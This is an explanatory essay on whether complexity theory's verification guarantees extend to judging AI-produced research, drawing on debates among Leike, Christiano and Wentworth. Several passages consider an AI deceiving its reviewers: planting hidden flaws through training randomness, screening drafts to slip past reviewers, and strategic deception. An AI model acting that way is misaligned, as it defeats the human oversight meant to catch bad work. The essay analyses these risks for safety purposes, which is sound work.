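# Complexity-theory guarantees and research claims that have no formal specification

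## What complexity theory promises about checking answers

Computational complexity theory is the study of how much time, memory and other resources it takes to solve problems. Some of its best-known results and conjectures describe problems whose answers take far fewer resources to check than to find. People who expect AI systems to take over scientific research have applied this idea to research itself, arguing that if checking is easier than finding, humans could let machines produce the research and check it themselves. But the theorems concern questions with a test of correctness fixed in advance, and there is no such test for claims that a piece of research is important, conceptually sound or likely to lead to valuable further work.

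### Predicates, P and NP

A decision problem is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions of one form. "Does this partly filled sudoku grid have a solution?" is a decision problem once the grids may have any size. (Ordinary sudoku has only finitely many grids, so a large enough lookup table would settle them all.)

A verification predicate is a fixed rule, R(x, w), that determines whether a proposed answer w to a question x is correct. For sudoku, x is the partly filled grid and w is a full one. The answer is correct if w keeps the numbers already in x and no row, column or box repeats a number. Applying R takes no judgment, so two people who apply it to the same pair of grids get the same verdict.

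P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. NP is the class of decision problems whose yes answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. More exactly, a problem is in NP if there are a polynomial-time predicate R and a polynomial p such that, for every question x:

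the answer to x is yes if and only if some w of length at most p(|x|) satisfies R(x, w).

Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore w and solve the problem from scratch. Whether every problem in NP is also in P is the P versus NP question, which was still open in early December 2026. Trying every w always works in principle, but it can take too long to be practical. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, so a machine that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

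For many standard problems, a fast method for deciding whether a solution exists also gives a researcher a fast way to find one. In satisfiability, or SAT, the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Someone with a fast method for answering it could set the first variable to true, check whether the rest still has a solution, switch the variable to false if it does not, and move on to the next. For a formula with n variables, this means using the method about n times. SAT is also NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

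If P = NP, then whenever R is quick to run, it is also quick to find a w that passes R, if one exists. If P ≠ NP, then for some quick R, no fast algorithm finds a passing w for every question that has one. Neither statement means anything without an R. P ≠ NP would also concern only the hardest questions as questions grow longer, so it would not settle how hard a typical question is.

### Interactive proofs

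An interactive proof replaces the single message of an NP proof with an exchange between a verifier and a prover. The verifier runs in polynomial time and can toss coins. The prover has unlimited computing power, and the verifier has no reason to trust it. Completeness requires that when the true answer is yes, an honest prover gets the verifier to accept with probability at least 2/3. Soundness requires that when the true answer is no, no prover can get the verifier to accept with probability above 1/3. The exact fractions hardly matter, because the verifier can repeat the protocol and take a majority vote, which shrinks the chance of error exponentially with the number of repetitions.

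Suppose a prover claims that two networks differ, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. There is no known form of short written proof that works for every such pair. But the verifier can secretly pick one network at random, shuffle its labels, and ask the prover which network was picked. If the networks differ, a powerful prover always answers correctly. If they are the same network under different labels, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal the verifier's choice, and the prover can only guess. Its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

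Around 1990, Adi Shamir built on other researchers' work to prove that the problems that have interactive proofs are exactly those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes (IP = PSPACE). These include deciding who wins a board game under perfect play, on a board of any size, when the game must end after a polynomial number of moves. A verifier could check the claim "White wins" without being able to analyse the game.

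The proof turns the logical formula inside the question into a polynomial over a finite number system, replacing "A and B" with the product AB and "A or B" with 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B). The prover makes claims about polynomials that each summarise an enormous number of cases, and the verifier tests these claims at random points. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a false claim almost always fails. At the end, the verifier evaluates the formula at numbers that stand for neither true nor false. It can do this because it has the formula written out. The step has no obvious counterpart when a human judge takes the formula's place.

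Soundness makes these results attractive to people who worry about AI, because the guarantee holds against every prover, including one that is much cleverer than the verifier and is trying to deceive it. But the guarantee only rules out accepting a false answer, and the problem's definition fixes which answers are false before the prover and verifier interact.

### A worked check: the Jacobian conjecture

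A mathematical result from July 2026 shows how little work it can take to check an answer. It concerns the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebraic geometry about polynomial maps, which are rules that send each point to another point whose coordinates are polynomials in the original ones. Every such map has a Jacobian determinant, an expression that combines the rates at which each output changes with each input. Wherever the determinant is not zero, the map has an inverse near that point. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse everywhere.

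Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample in a casual post on X, as Monash Lens reported in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* (2026). He had used Anthropic's model Claude Fable to find it. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), wrote the map out in full. It sends a point (a, b, c) to the point with these coordinates:

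- (1 + ab)³c + b²(1 + ab)(4 + 3ab)
- b + 3a(1 + ab)²c + 3ab²(4 + 3ab)
- 2a − 3a²b − a³c

The question x is whether the conjecture fails in three dimensions. The proposed answer w is this map together with two points. R holds exactly when the determinant is a nonzero constant, the two points differ, and the map sends both to the same point.

For the first part a checker takes nine derivatives, forms a three-by-three determinant and multiplies it out. Every term that contains a, b or c cancels, and −2 remains. For the others, take the points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2), which plainly differ. At (0, 0, −1/4) the formulas give (−1/4, 0, 0) at once. At (1, −3/2, 13/2) the product ab is −3/2, so 1 + ab and 4 + 3ab both equal −1/2, and the three coordinates are:

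- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

An inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to two different points, so no inverse exists. A patient student can check all of this by hand. Formal computer checks followed within a day. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checks the map in the proof assistant Isabelle, and a check in another proof assistant, Lean, appeared on the same date.

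Finding the map was much harder. The determinant of a degree-seven map in three variables can have degree as high as 18, so roughly 1,300 coefficients must vanish for it to be constant. The map's three coordinate polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. Tao concluded that brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map. That estimate is informal and unrelated to P ≠ NP, because P and NP classify infinite families of questions and this is a single question. The example does share with NP a predicate for checking answers, which was available as soon as the conjecture was stated precisely.

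The check establishes only what R specifies. It shows that the conjecture is false in three dimensions, and hence in all higher ones, but not why the map works. The two-dimensional case is still open. The bare formulas looked like "a massive miracle" to Tao, who wrote his post to reduce the number of miracles. In his account, the map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic has three linear factors, so it splits into a linear and a quadratic part in three ways, which is why several points share an image. He still had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one step, and no proof assistant has a rule for deciding when an explanation is satisfactory.

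### How the idea entered arguments about AI research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their users and developers intend. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (Transformer, 2026) reports that the leading AI companies expect to hand much of this research to AI, because they fear that human researchers will not keep pace with systems that help to build their own successors. Whether that is safe depends heavily on whether people can check the research that AI produces.

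Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), a defence of OpenAI's strategy at the time, made the argument explicit. Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wanted AI to produce most alignment work and people to concentrate on evaluating it. The AI would not need to be fully aligned, because people would mistrust its output anyway and discard whatever they could not rigorously evaluate. The plan therefore depends almost entirely on his claim that evaluation is easier than generation.

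He supported the claim with five kinds of example, one of them from complexity theory. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, he wrote, which would make the claim formally true for a large class of problems. He added that SAT solving, proof search and similar tasks show the same pattern in practice, at least for the algorithms people have thought of. The other examples came from ordinary life. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could not play themselves, shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build, and employers spend far less time judging their staff's work than the staff spend doing it.

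Leike's last example was academic research. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours by his estimate, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, since two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree about 62% of the time. Agreement also shows only that reviewers share a standard, not whether that standard tracks the worth of the research. Leike partly conceded this by limiting his conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, for which the committee's decision is the test.

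He did not claim that the examples prove the case for alignment research, only that they are "gesturing very heavily" in that direction. He also listed exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether some scrambled data is an encrypted dog. Work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. For instance, a malicious AI could plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the randomness in its training, and a reviewer who did not know of the trick would miss it. He also said that researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual alignment work is real progress. But he argued that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human research would be in trouble too, because whoever found a solution could not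 convince anybody else to use it.

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, has defended a similar view of research and development in general, based on practical experience. He argued that a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it, even in an area that nobody has formalised yet. He also argued that it is easier to confirm that general relativity explains the known phenomena than to invent the theory, and easier to test a graphics chip than to build one. He thought the same was true of philosophy papers and alignment ideas, though he granted that the evidence there is less objective. His examples did not include P versus NP, which other people brought into the discussion. One of them noted in passing that solutions to NP problems are by definition easy to verify.

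John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) traces most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI to this one belief. He wrote that if verification is generally easy, delegating alignment work to AI makes total sense. Wentworth thinks it is generally hard, because people who delegate often do not know what to pay attention to and will accept work that is bad in ways they never notice. Some readers objected that he had changed the claim, since "easier than generation" does not mean "easy". The objection is fair to Christiano, but it also exposes a weakness in borrowing from complexity theory. Membership in NP limits how long checking can take, regardless of how long it takes to find an answer. The everyday examples mostly show only that checking is easier than producing, and it can still be too hard for the people who have to do it.

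Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* presents a later version of the idea without theorems or any mention of P or NP. It starts with sudoku and with websites, which take engineers years to write but a layperson minutes to try out. His "verifier's law" says that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. He lists five conditions that make a task suitable for this training: people agree on what a good solution is; checking one takes seconds; many solutions can be checked at once; the verdict closely tracks quality; and solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed. The first condition, agreement, plays the same role as R in the definition of NP. Wei also observes that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing an answer key or test cases beforehand, which amounts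 to writing R. He expects difficulty where nobody has done so. For example, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

Later results on tasks with a fixed score have supported Wei's view. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* (2026), the task was to train a strong model under the supervision of a weak one, and the score was the share of a performance gap that the training closed. Two human researchers reached 23% in seven days. Claude agents then reached 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten known faults in AI models, such as deception and flattery. The best of the agents' methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight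 hours each. Chen et al. chose these faults partly because public benchmarks for them already existed, so no fallible human had to decide whether a fix worked.

Somebody still had to devise the benchmarks. Cotton-Barratt (*Three types of automated alignment work*, 2026) separates running experiments from conceptual research, the theoretical or judgement-driven work of understanding what the field is aiming for, and counts benchmark design as conceptual. If he is right, then writing the specification, a statement of the question and of what counts as success that is precise enough to define R, is part of the work people hope to delegate. Wentworth doubts that he could write one even for choosing a refrigerator. It is unclear how much of the promise of easy checking still holds when nobody has written down R.

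## Why a claim without a fixed test falls outside the theorems

Two founders of artificial intelligence asked for something like R well before anyone had defined NP. In 1956 John McCarthy called an intellectual problem well-defined if there is a test for proposed solutions. The test had to confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps but could run forever on a wrong one. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1961 that a well-defined problem comes with a systematic way to decide when a proposed solution is acceptable. Once there is such a test, the remaining difficulty is finding a passing solution in a reasonable time, which complexity theorists went on to study.

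The theorems start from a stated question. Brain Inspired's *BI 240 Cristopher Moore*, a podcast episode about complexity and the brain, opens with the demand that people state their problem clearly, as an input and a question about that input.

In a 1973 paper, Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, described the problems that this demand leaves out. He listed the features of a well-structured problem, starting with a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. A problem that lacks some of these features is ill-structured. His main example was an architect designing a house. The architect starts without a criterion for sorting all possible houses into good and bad ones, and works out the requirements along the way, partly by asking the client and partly because each decision raises new questions. Simon thought the boundary between the two kinds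 of problem was vague, and that people spend much of their effort on giving problems a structure, so a problem that starts without a test can gain one later.

### The argument in numbered steps

The case against borrowing from complexity theory to support claims about research can be set out like this:

1. The theorems concern problems with a standard of correctness that does not depend on which answer anyone gives.
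2. Building a verifier with the promised guarantees takes a written version of that standard.
3. Nobody has written one for the claim that a piece of research is important, conceptually sound or likely to be fruitful.
4. Letting the verifier settle the standard after it has seen the answer does not fill the gap, because the guarantees then hold no matter what the verifier accepts.
5. So the theorems guarantee nothing about checking such claims.

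People may still be good judges of research, and judging it may still take much less work than producing it, but evidence for either claim has to come from outside complexity theory.

A complexity class is a collection of problems, each with a fixed set of inputs for which the answer is yes. A claim without such a set does not belong to any complexity class, however large the class is. A reader of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* brought up the PCP theorem, which concerns proofs written so that a verifier can spot-check a few random places instead of reading everything. Related results cover problems whose proofs are exponentially longer than the question. In this sense a very large class of problems is easy to verify, but each of them still has a fixed set of yes inputs.

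### Problems that are defined but hard to verify

The first step requires a fixed standard, but checking a claim against it need not be quick. One example is counting the assignments that satisfy a logical formula. "A or B" is true under three of the four possible assignments. If someone claims that exactly five billion assignments satisfy a formula with 100 variables, they can easily show that any one of the five billion works. Showing that no others work is hard, and no known type of short proof does it for every formula. The claim still has a fixed standard because the formula has a definite number of satisfying assignments.

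Carsten Lund and colleagues found an interactive proof for such counts around 1990, just before Shamir's theorem. To see where the verifier uses the formula, suppose a prover claims that four assignments satisfy "A or B", when only three do. As a polynomial, the formula becomes p(A, B) = A + B − AB, which equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, so numbers wrap round to 0 after 100.

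- The prover has to add up p over both values of B and state the result as a polynomial in A. The honest result is A + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3. To support a count of 4, the prover sends 2A + 1 instead, whose values are 1 and 3.
- The verifier picks a random number for A, say 5. The false polynomial gives 11 there and the honest one would give 6, so the prover now has to defend 11.
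- The prover has to state p(5, B) as a polynomial in B. The honest one is 5 − 4B, and its values at 0 and 1 add up to 6. To reach 11, the prover sends 5 + B.
- The verifier picks a random number for B, say 7. The false polynomial gives 12. The verifier then works out p(5, 7) from the formula, gets −23, which is 78 modulo 101, and rejects the claim.

Two different straight-line polynomials agree at no more than one of the 101 points, so the prover escapes detection with a probability of at most 2/101, or about 2%. A larger prime makes this probability smaller. The prover can carry a false claim from one polynomial to the next, but in the last step the verifier uses the formula to calculate a value to compare with 12. Without the formula, it could not make that comparison.

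Wentworth's post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* uses the halting problem as a counterexample. Generating a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, is trivial, but no algorithm can verify whether an arbitrary program halts. Wentworth argued that people get the intuition that verification is easier from NP, which contains only problems with easy verification. NP therefore justifies only the conclusion that verification is easier than generation among problems for which verification is easy, which he called a rather less impressive claim.

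Wentworth's readers found several faults with the comparison. The person who generates a program can choose a simple one, while the verifier has to handle every possible program. One reader said that "verify" ought to mean checking a proof that comes with the answer, and Wentworth's generator offers no proof. A verifier who may ask for one can reject any program whose proof is too hard to follow. Another reader suggested a cleaner example, numbers that are the product of two primes. They are easy to make by multiplying, but a large one is very hard to recognise from the product alone. However, whoever made the number knows its factors and can provide them, which makes checking easy too.

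A third reader gave a short proof that for a fixed decision problem, with a free choice of what counts as a proof, checking never has to be harder than solving, because the checker can take an empty proof and run the solver. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, compares finding true statements about a program with checking given ones, and formalizes the common belief that finding them is harder.

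The halting example is therefore a weaker warning about delegation than it looks, and the theorems still cover it. In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time verifier can check the claim that a program halts, however long the program runs, by questioning two provers. The provers have unlimited computing power and share entangled quantum particles, but cannot talk to each other. Nobody could build such provers, but the result depends on "halts" having an exact meaning.

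Missing information can also make the answer to a defined question hard to verify. In the comments on *My AI Model Delta*, Wentworth imagines being one of 100 workers on an expensive product that gets only one launch. His job is a backup connector, and the product fails. There is presumably an answer to whether he did his job correctly, but finding it would take a long investigation. He makes a similar point about a paper on a particular protein's role in inflammation during skull surgery. He could look for signs of invented data or statistical tricks, but the paper alone does not contain enough information to show whether its result is right. Complexity theorists assume that the verifier has the whole question, but in empirical research much of the information needed to check a claim is outside the paper.

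### The refrigerator

Wentworth's best-known example in that discussion is choosing the refrigerator that is best for him by his own long-term values. He says he has no idea how to write down a test for that. A perfect physical simulation of himself would not help, because neither what he says he values nor what he chooses is the same as his long-term values. If an AI gave him a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator was best, he still could not tell whether the proof's assumptions described his values correctly. He concludes that the problem is not in NP.

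A commenter agreed but thought the conclusion hid the real trouble, which was that the word "problem" was being used in two senses. In complexity theory, a problem is a formal question that can be posed as a computational task. Counting satisfying assignments is one example, and it is easy to describe a method that solves it, given an enormous amount of time. Choosing a refrigerator has no such method, fast or slow. The commenter added that if Wentworth could write a quick function that scored each refrigerator, the problem would be in P, since he could score every model in the shop and take the highest. All the difficulty would then be in writing the function. Another reader said more bluntly that the obstacle is not knowing how to verify a solution, and that computing power has nothing to do with it.

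The Alignment Research Center (ARC) makes the same distinction in an account of its own plans. Its researchers want mathematical tools for estimating how an AI model will behave, and one thing they need is "something to align to". They describe this as a function that scores the goodness of a model's outputs, or perhaps of states of the world. They would accept a slow and impractical function, but it has to be mathematically well-defined.

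Research is partly like the counting problem and partly like the refrigerator. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (2025) quotes the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who wrote in 1991 that referees who receive such a proof need not bother about correctness and can concentrate on whether the paper is "interesting and new". A computer can check correctness because there is a fixed test for it. Novelty might have a fixed test too, if it meant only that the theorem does not appear in a certain database. De Bruijn left the question of interest to the referees, and nobody has since written a rule for it that referees would accept in place of their own judgement.

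Even if importance is objective and there is a standard for it that people haven't found, nobody can build a verifier around a standard that nobody knows. Any set of finite texts counts as a decision problem, including sets that nobody can describe, so if there is a sharp set of important papers, it counts too. That removes the obstacle in the first step of the argument but not the one in the second. One of Wentworth's readers made a related point about halting. For any single program, there is an algorithm that correctly answers whether it halts, because either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct. This doesn't help someone who doesn't know which one to run.

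### Choosing the standard after the answer

Perhaps the verifier's verdict could serve as the standard when a claim has no fixed test. Referees, for example, regularly judge importance without a formula. Whether the guarantees would then apply depends on the order of events.

Soundness depends on the order of three choices. The problem's definition comes first and fixes which claims are true, so the provers cannot change that. Someone then designs the verifier, and the provers are chosen last. They may therefore know everything about the verifier except its future coin tosses, and it will still accept a false claim with probability at most 1/3.

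The protocol for showing that two networks differ also depends on the order of its steps. Twenty right answers in a row are strong evidence because the verifier picks each network before it receives the prover's answer. If the verifier instead decided which network it had picked after receiving each answer, and always agreed with the prover, all twenty answers would count as right whether or not the networks differed.

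If a standard is defined as whatever its verifier accepts, a verifier that doesn't use randomness automatically satisfies soundness and completeness. For example, suppose a verifier accepts every paper with a blue cover, and "important" means "accepted by this verifier". No prover can get an unimportant paper accepted, and every important paper is accepted, so soundness and completeness both hold with no chance of error. The same is true of a verifier that accepts everything, since there are then no false claims for it to accept. For a verifier that tosses coins, a claim can be defined as true if some prover can get it accepted with a probability above 1/3, which makes any such verifier sound.

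These definitions are mathematically valid, since any predicate that can be checked in polynomial time defines a problem in NP, even "has a blue cover". The mistake is to then read "important" in its ordinary sense and believe that a theorem supports that reading. The specification gap, which is the set of cases where the stated test disagrees with what people meant by success, would then include much of the literature. Soundness does not limit the size of this gap, because the definition of soundness does not refer to what people meant.

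Referees often adjust their standards as they read. They may forgive one paper's lack of applications because it is elegant, then forgive the next paper's clumsy proofs because it has useful applications. Often this is reasonable, since readers can learn from a good paper what to look for. But it also gives an author some influence over the test the paper will face. An honest author may not exploit this, but a guarantee against every prover has to cover the author who exploits it best, possibly by changing the referees' minds about what matters.

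If the referees' habits are stable, one could define a fixed predicate that is true of a paper when these referees would accept it after reading it. The theorems might then apply, with human judgement as an oracle, but to a question about the referees and not directly about the paper. Fixing the criteria before the referees receive the work also prevents the author from changing them, though the criteria may still be bad.

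### Why settling P versus NP would not help

Easy checking is part of the definition of NP. People often cite P ≠ NP to support the claim that checking is easy, which slightly misstates its role. A proof that P ≠ NP would add that some problems in NP are hard to solve. It would not make anything easier to check or bring any new question into NP, so it would not show whether people can check claims about importance.

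A proof that P = NP could have dramatic effects if it came with a practical algorithm. The logician Kurt Gödel described them in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, before the question had its present name. He wrote that if a machine could find any existing proof of a given length quickly enough, it could replace the mathematician's reasoning about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. With such an algorithm, researchers could answer any question whose proposed answers a fixed test could check quickly. They would still have to decide which theorems were worth proving, and would probably spend most of their time on questions without such a test.

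In the discussion of the refrigerator, Wentworth put the probability that P = NP at around 10–15%, which he guessed was high compared with most of his readers' estimates. Neither his pessimism about delegating research to AI nor Christiano's optimism about it depends on how likely P = NP is.

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, examined an argument that computational complexity will prevent AI from becoming much more powerful than humans. He found that it ignores the many conditions under which the theorems hold. For instance, a problem's complexity class may overstate the difficulty of the cases people care about, and a small advantage on individual tasks can have large consequences in the world. His objection applies equally to complexity bounds that people would like to use for supervising AI.

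### The reply from everyday recognition

Many people who hope to delegate research to AI could accept all five steps without changing their plans. They think people can observe directly that recognising good work is easier than producing it, and that P versus NP only illustrates this.

Christiano defended this position in a discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an early post by Leike about building an AI that is just good enough to speed up alignment research. Wentworth had objected that if developers select proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, they also select ones that fool the reviewer. He called this Goodhart's problem, after the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. He wrote that evaluation is not easier than generation where this is the main problem.

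Christiano answered that the size of the problem depends on the field. He said evaluation is clearly much easier than generation in mathematics. He also saw massive gaps between recognition and generation in physics and computer science, "even if you don't have formal theorem statements". He granted that in other fields everything rests on complicated judgements, and searching for clever arguments achieves little. He placed alignment somewhere in the middle, with large differences between its strands.

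A lot of ordinary experience suggests that people can check work more easily than they can produce it, even without a formal test. A commenter defending this view under Wentworth's post on halting programs observed that reviewing papers is easier than writing them, that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit, and that people can tell whether software is useful to them without being able to write it. Nobody in these cases has a formal test for "useful" or "good". In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith adds that human evaluation has a decent track record in biology, physics and computer science, or at least a better one than in philosophy and futurism. He thinks a lot of alignment research is comparable to work in the three sciences. The lack of a theorem seems a poor reason to discard all this evidence.

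Wentworth replied to Christiano that the fields where evaluation is easy are those where researchers have already found robust mathematical formulations of their main concepts. Even in physics, he argued, evaluation is not easy where such formulations are missing, and alignment does not have them yet. Christiano answered that people also find it easier to recognise robust formulations than to come up with them. If he is right, people could ask an AI to propose a definition of a vague idea and then judge for themselves whether it was good.

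In the 1930s the logician Alonzo Church proposed a definition of a computable function, which Gödel found thoroughly unsatisfactory. Alan Turing's 1936 definition, based on a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, convinced him. No formal test could have shown that Turing was right, because the informal idea of computability was what needed defining. Even so, far more people have recognised the merit of Turing's definition than could have invented it. But the two definitions cover the same functions. Gödel had rejected a correct definition because Church had not given him enough reason to believe in it, so his verdict depended on the presentation as well as the content.

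It is harder to say what happens when the author is trying to deceive the reviewer. In the discussion of halting programs, one side argued that reviewing is easier than writing only because reviewers do not have to catch everything. If missing a mistake carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The other side replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers either if making a mistake carried the same penalty. On this view, delegation only requires a meaningful probability of catching bad work, and AI can help raise that probability. It may be extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but it is usually easy to confirm a correct report of one, if necessary by carrying out the attack.

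The two sides also disagreed about the evidence. The sceptic argued that people would mostly miss successful deceptions, so a shortage of known cases proves little. This worry is reasonable, but the defender of recognition had a good answer to part of it. Researchers can look for tricks that take an hour to spot, then ten hours, then a hundred, and see how the difficulty grows. The defender had looked at some entries to a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out. Such tests are easiest in fields like software security, where an attack eventually either works or fails. A critic who calls a paper conceptually confused can't demonstrate the fault in a comparable way, and the paper's author can dispute the critic's standard as well as the charge.

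Another reader pointed out a limit to the use of AI critics. If people can trust an AI when it identifies a specific flaw but not when it reports that everything is fine, they can fix one flaw after another without ever learning that none remain. In complexity theory terms, a flaw can have a short proof even when the absence of flaws does not. This may be acceptable for ordinary work, since customers often put up with imperfect software. But Wentworth argued that for systems that could kill everybody, a single property that is both necessary for safety and hard to verify is enough to block delegation. He offered strategic deception as a candidate.

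People's ability to recognize good work gives them an advantage, on average, with familiar kinds of work. Suppose reviewers have passed only 5% of the flawed papers they received. That would be an excellent filter for many purposes, but the 5% is an average over papers that human authors happened to write. An author who can predict the reviewers' reactions could draft 100 flawed papers and submit the one most likely to pass. If each draft had an independent 5% chance of passing, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one of them would pass.

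A verifier in an interactive proof is much better protected than a reviewer, because its questions depend on coins it tosses only after the prover has committed to an answer. The prover cannot screen its drafts against those questions. Repeating the protocol with fresh coins also makes an error less likely, whereas reviewers with the same blind spots may well pass the same bad paper every time they read it. Anyone who relies on reviewers to recognize good work has to replace this protection with evidence about how they perform against the system that will write the papers. Their long experience of judging one another's work supplies only some of that evidence.

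## What is undefined in judgements of importance, conceptual soundness and fruitfulness

Nobody has written a verification predicate for the claim that a piece of research is important, conceptually sound or fruitful, but the obstacle is different for each. People judge importance by several criteria and have no agreed way to combine them. Researchers often have a test for conceptual soundness, but they revise the test as the work proceeds. Fruitfulness, the amount and value of later work that a result makes possible, can perhaps be determined, but only years after anyone needed the answer. Solving one of these problems may not help with the others, since a committee that agreed on how to weigh its criteria would still have to wait to learn whether a result was fruitful.

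### Kuhn's five criteria

Philosophers of science have written much more about the choice between rival theories than about the importance of single papers. Kuhn (1972), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, listed five standard features of a good theory:

- Accuracy: its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations.
- Consistency: it contradicts neither itself nor accepted theories about related parts of nature.
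- Scope: its consequences extend far beyond what it was designed to explain.
- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected.
- Fruitfulness: it discloses new phenomena, or new relationships among known ones.

Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, thought these criteria were vital, but also that two scientists could accept all five and still choose different theories without either making a mistake.

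Criteria for choosing between theories, such as simplicity and accuracy, are imprecise. Whether Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy was simpler than Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy depends on the task. Calculating a planet's position on a given night took about the same labour with either. But to explain the rough pattern of the planets' motion, including why they sometimes seem to go backwards, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two. Even accuracy can favour different theories for different observations. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which the older phlogiston theory barely addressed. But the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do.

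The criteria also conflict. Consistency favoured Ptolemy's system, because the physics of the time relied on a stationary central earth to explain how stones fall and how water pumps work. Accuracy favoured neither system until Kepler drastically revised Copernicus's, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Kuhn pointed out that nobody would have made those improvements if nobody had found other reasons to prefer Copernicus's system.

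In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, the philosopher Samir Okasha (2011) treats conflict between criteria as a deeper problem than ambiguity. He argues that people can deal with an ambiguous criterion by splitting it into clear ones, for instance "fewer circles" and "less calculation", but they then have to decide how much each one counts.

Judging the importance of a paper is probably harder still, since there is no standard list of criteria. Even for theories, philosophers have proposed many lists besides Kuhn's. *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (Stegenga 2015) collects some of them, and one includes applicability to human needs, which could easily change the verdict on a paper in pure mathematics.

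### A cycle of three theories

Kuhn's complaint was that there are too many reasonable ways to combine the criteria, and nothing to single out the right one. Okasha asked whether there are any. He treated each criterion as a voter who ranks the theories, and applied a theorem about elections that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. It concerns rules that turn several rankings into one overall ranking, possibly with ties. Okasha argued that a reasonable rule for choosing theories should meet Arrow's four conditions:

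- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an overall ranking however the criteria rank the theories.
- Weak Pareto: a theory that beats another on every criterion beats it overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two theories depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no single criterion settles every comparison in which it favours one theory over another.

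Arrow proved that no rule meets all four once there are three or more alternatives. To see what can go wrong, take three theories and three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

Suppose we compare theories on accuracy, simplicity and scope, and the better theory is the one that wins on more criteria. If A beats B on accuracy and scope, B beats C on accuracy and simplicity, and C beats A on simplicity and scope, the comparisons form a cycle and no theory is best. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox among voters in 1785, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts.

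When judgements form a cycle, the order of comparison determines the winner. If a referee compares A with B first and then compares the winner with C, C wins. Starting with B and C makes A the winner, and starting with C and A makes B the winner. An untrusted author who controls the order could therefore choose the result without making a false statement about any theory.

Counting points avoids the cycle but violates independence. Suppose A is more accurate than B, and B is simpler than A. With two points for first place on each criterion and one for second, they tie at three points each. Now the author adds a theory D that is simpler than A but worse than B on both criteria. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, B gets five points and A gets four, so adding D makes B win even though nobody would choose D.

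With only two criteria, the proof of Arrow's theorem is short. Suppose accuracy ranks theory A above B, simplicity ranks B above A, and the rule ranks A at least as high as B. By independence, the rule must do so however the criteria rank the other theories. Now let accuracy rank the theories A, B, C and simplicity rank them B, C, A. The rule still ranks A at least as high as B, and it ranks B above C because both criteria do. So it ranks A above C, even though C is simpler. By independence, the rule follows accuracy whenever the two criteria disagree about A and C in this way. Repeating the step with other rankings extends this result to every pair, which makes accuracy a dictator. If the rule had ranked B above A at the start, the same steps would have made simplicity the dictator.

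### Ways around the theorem

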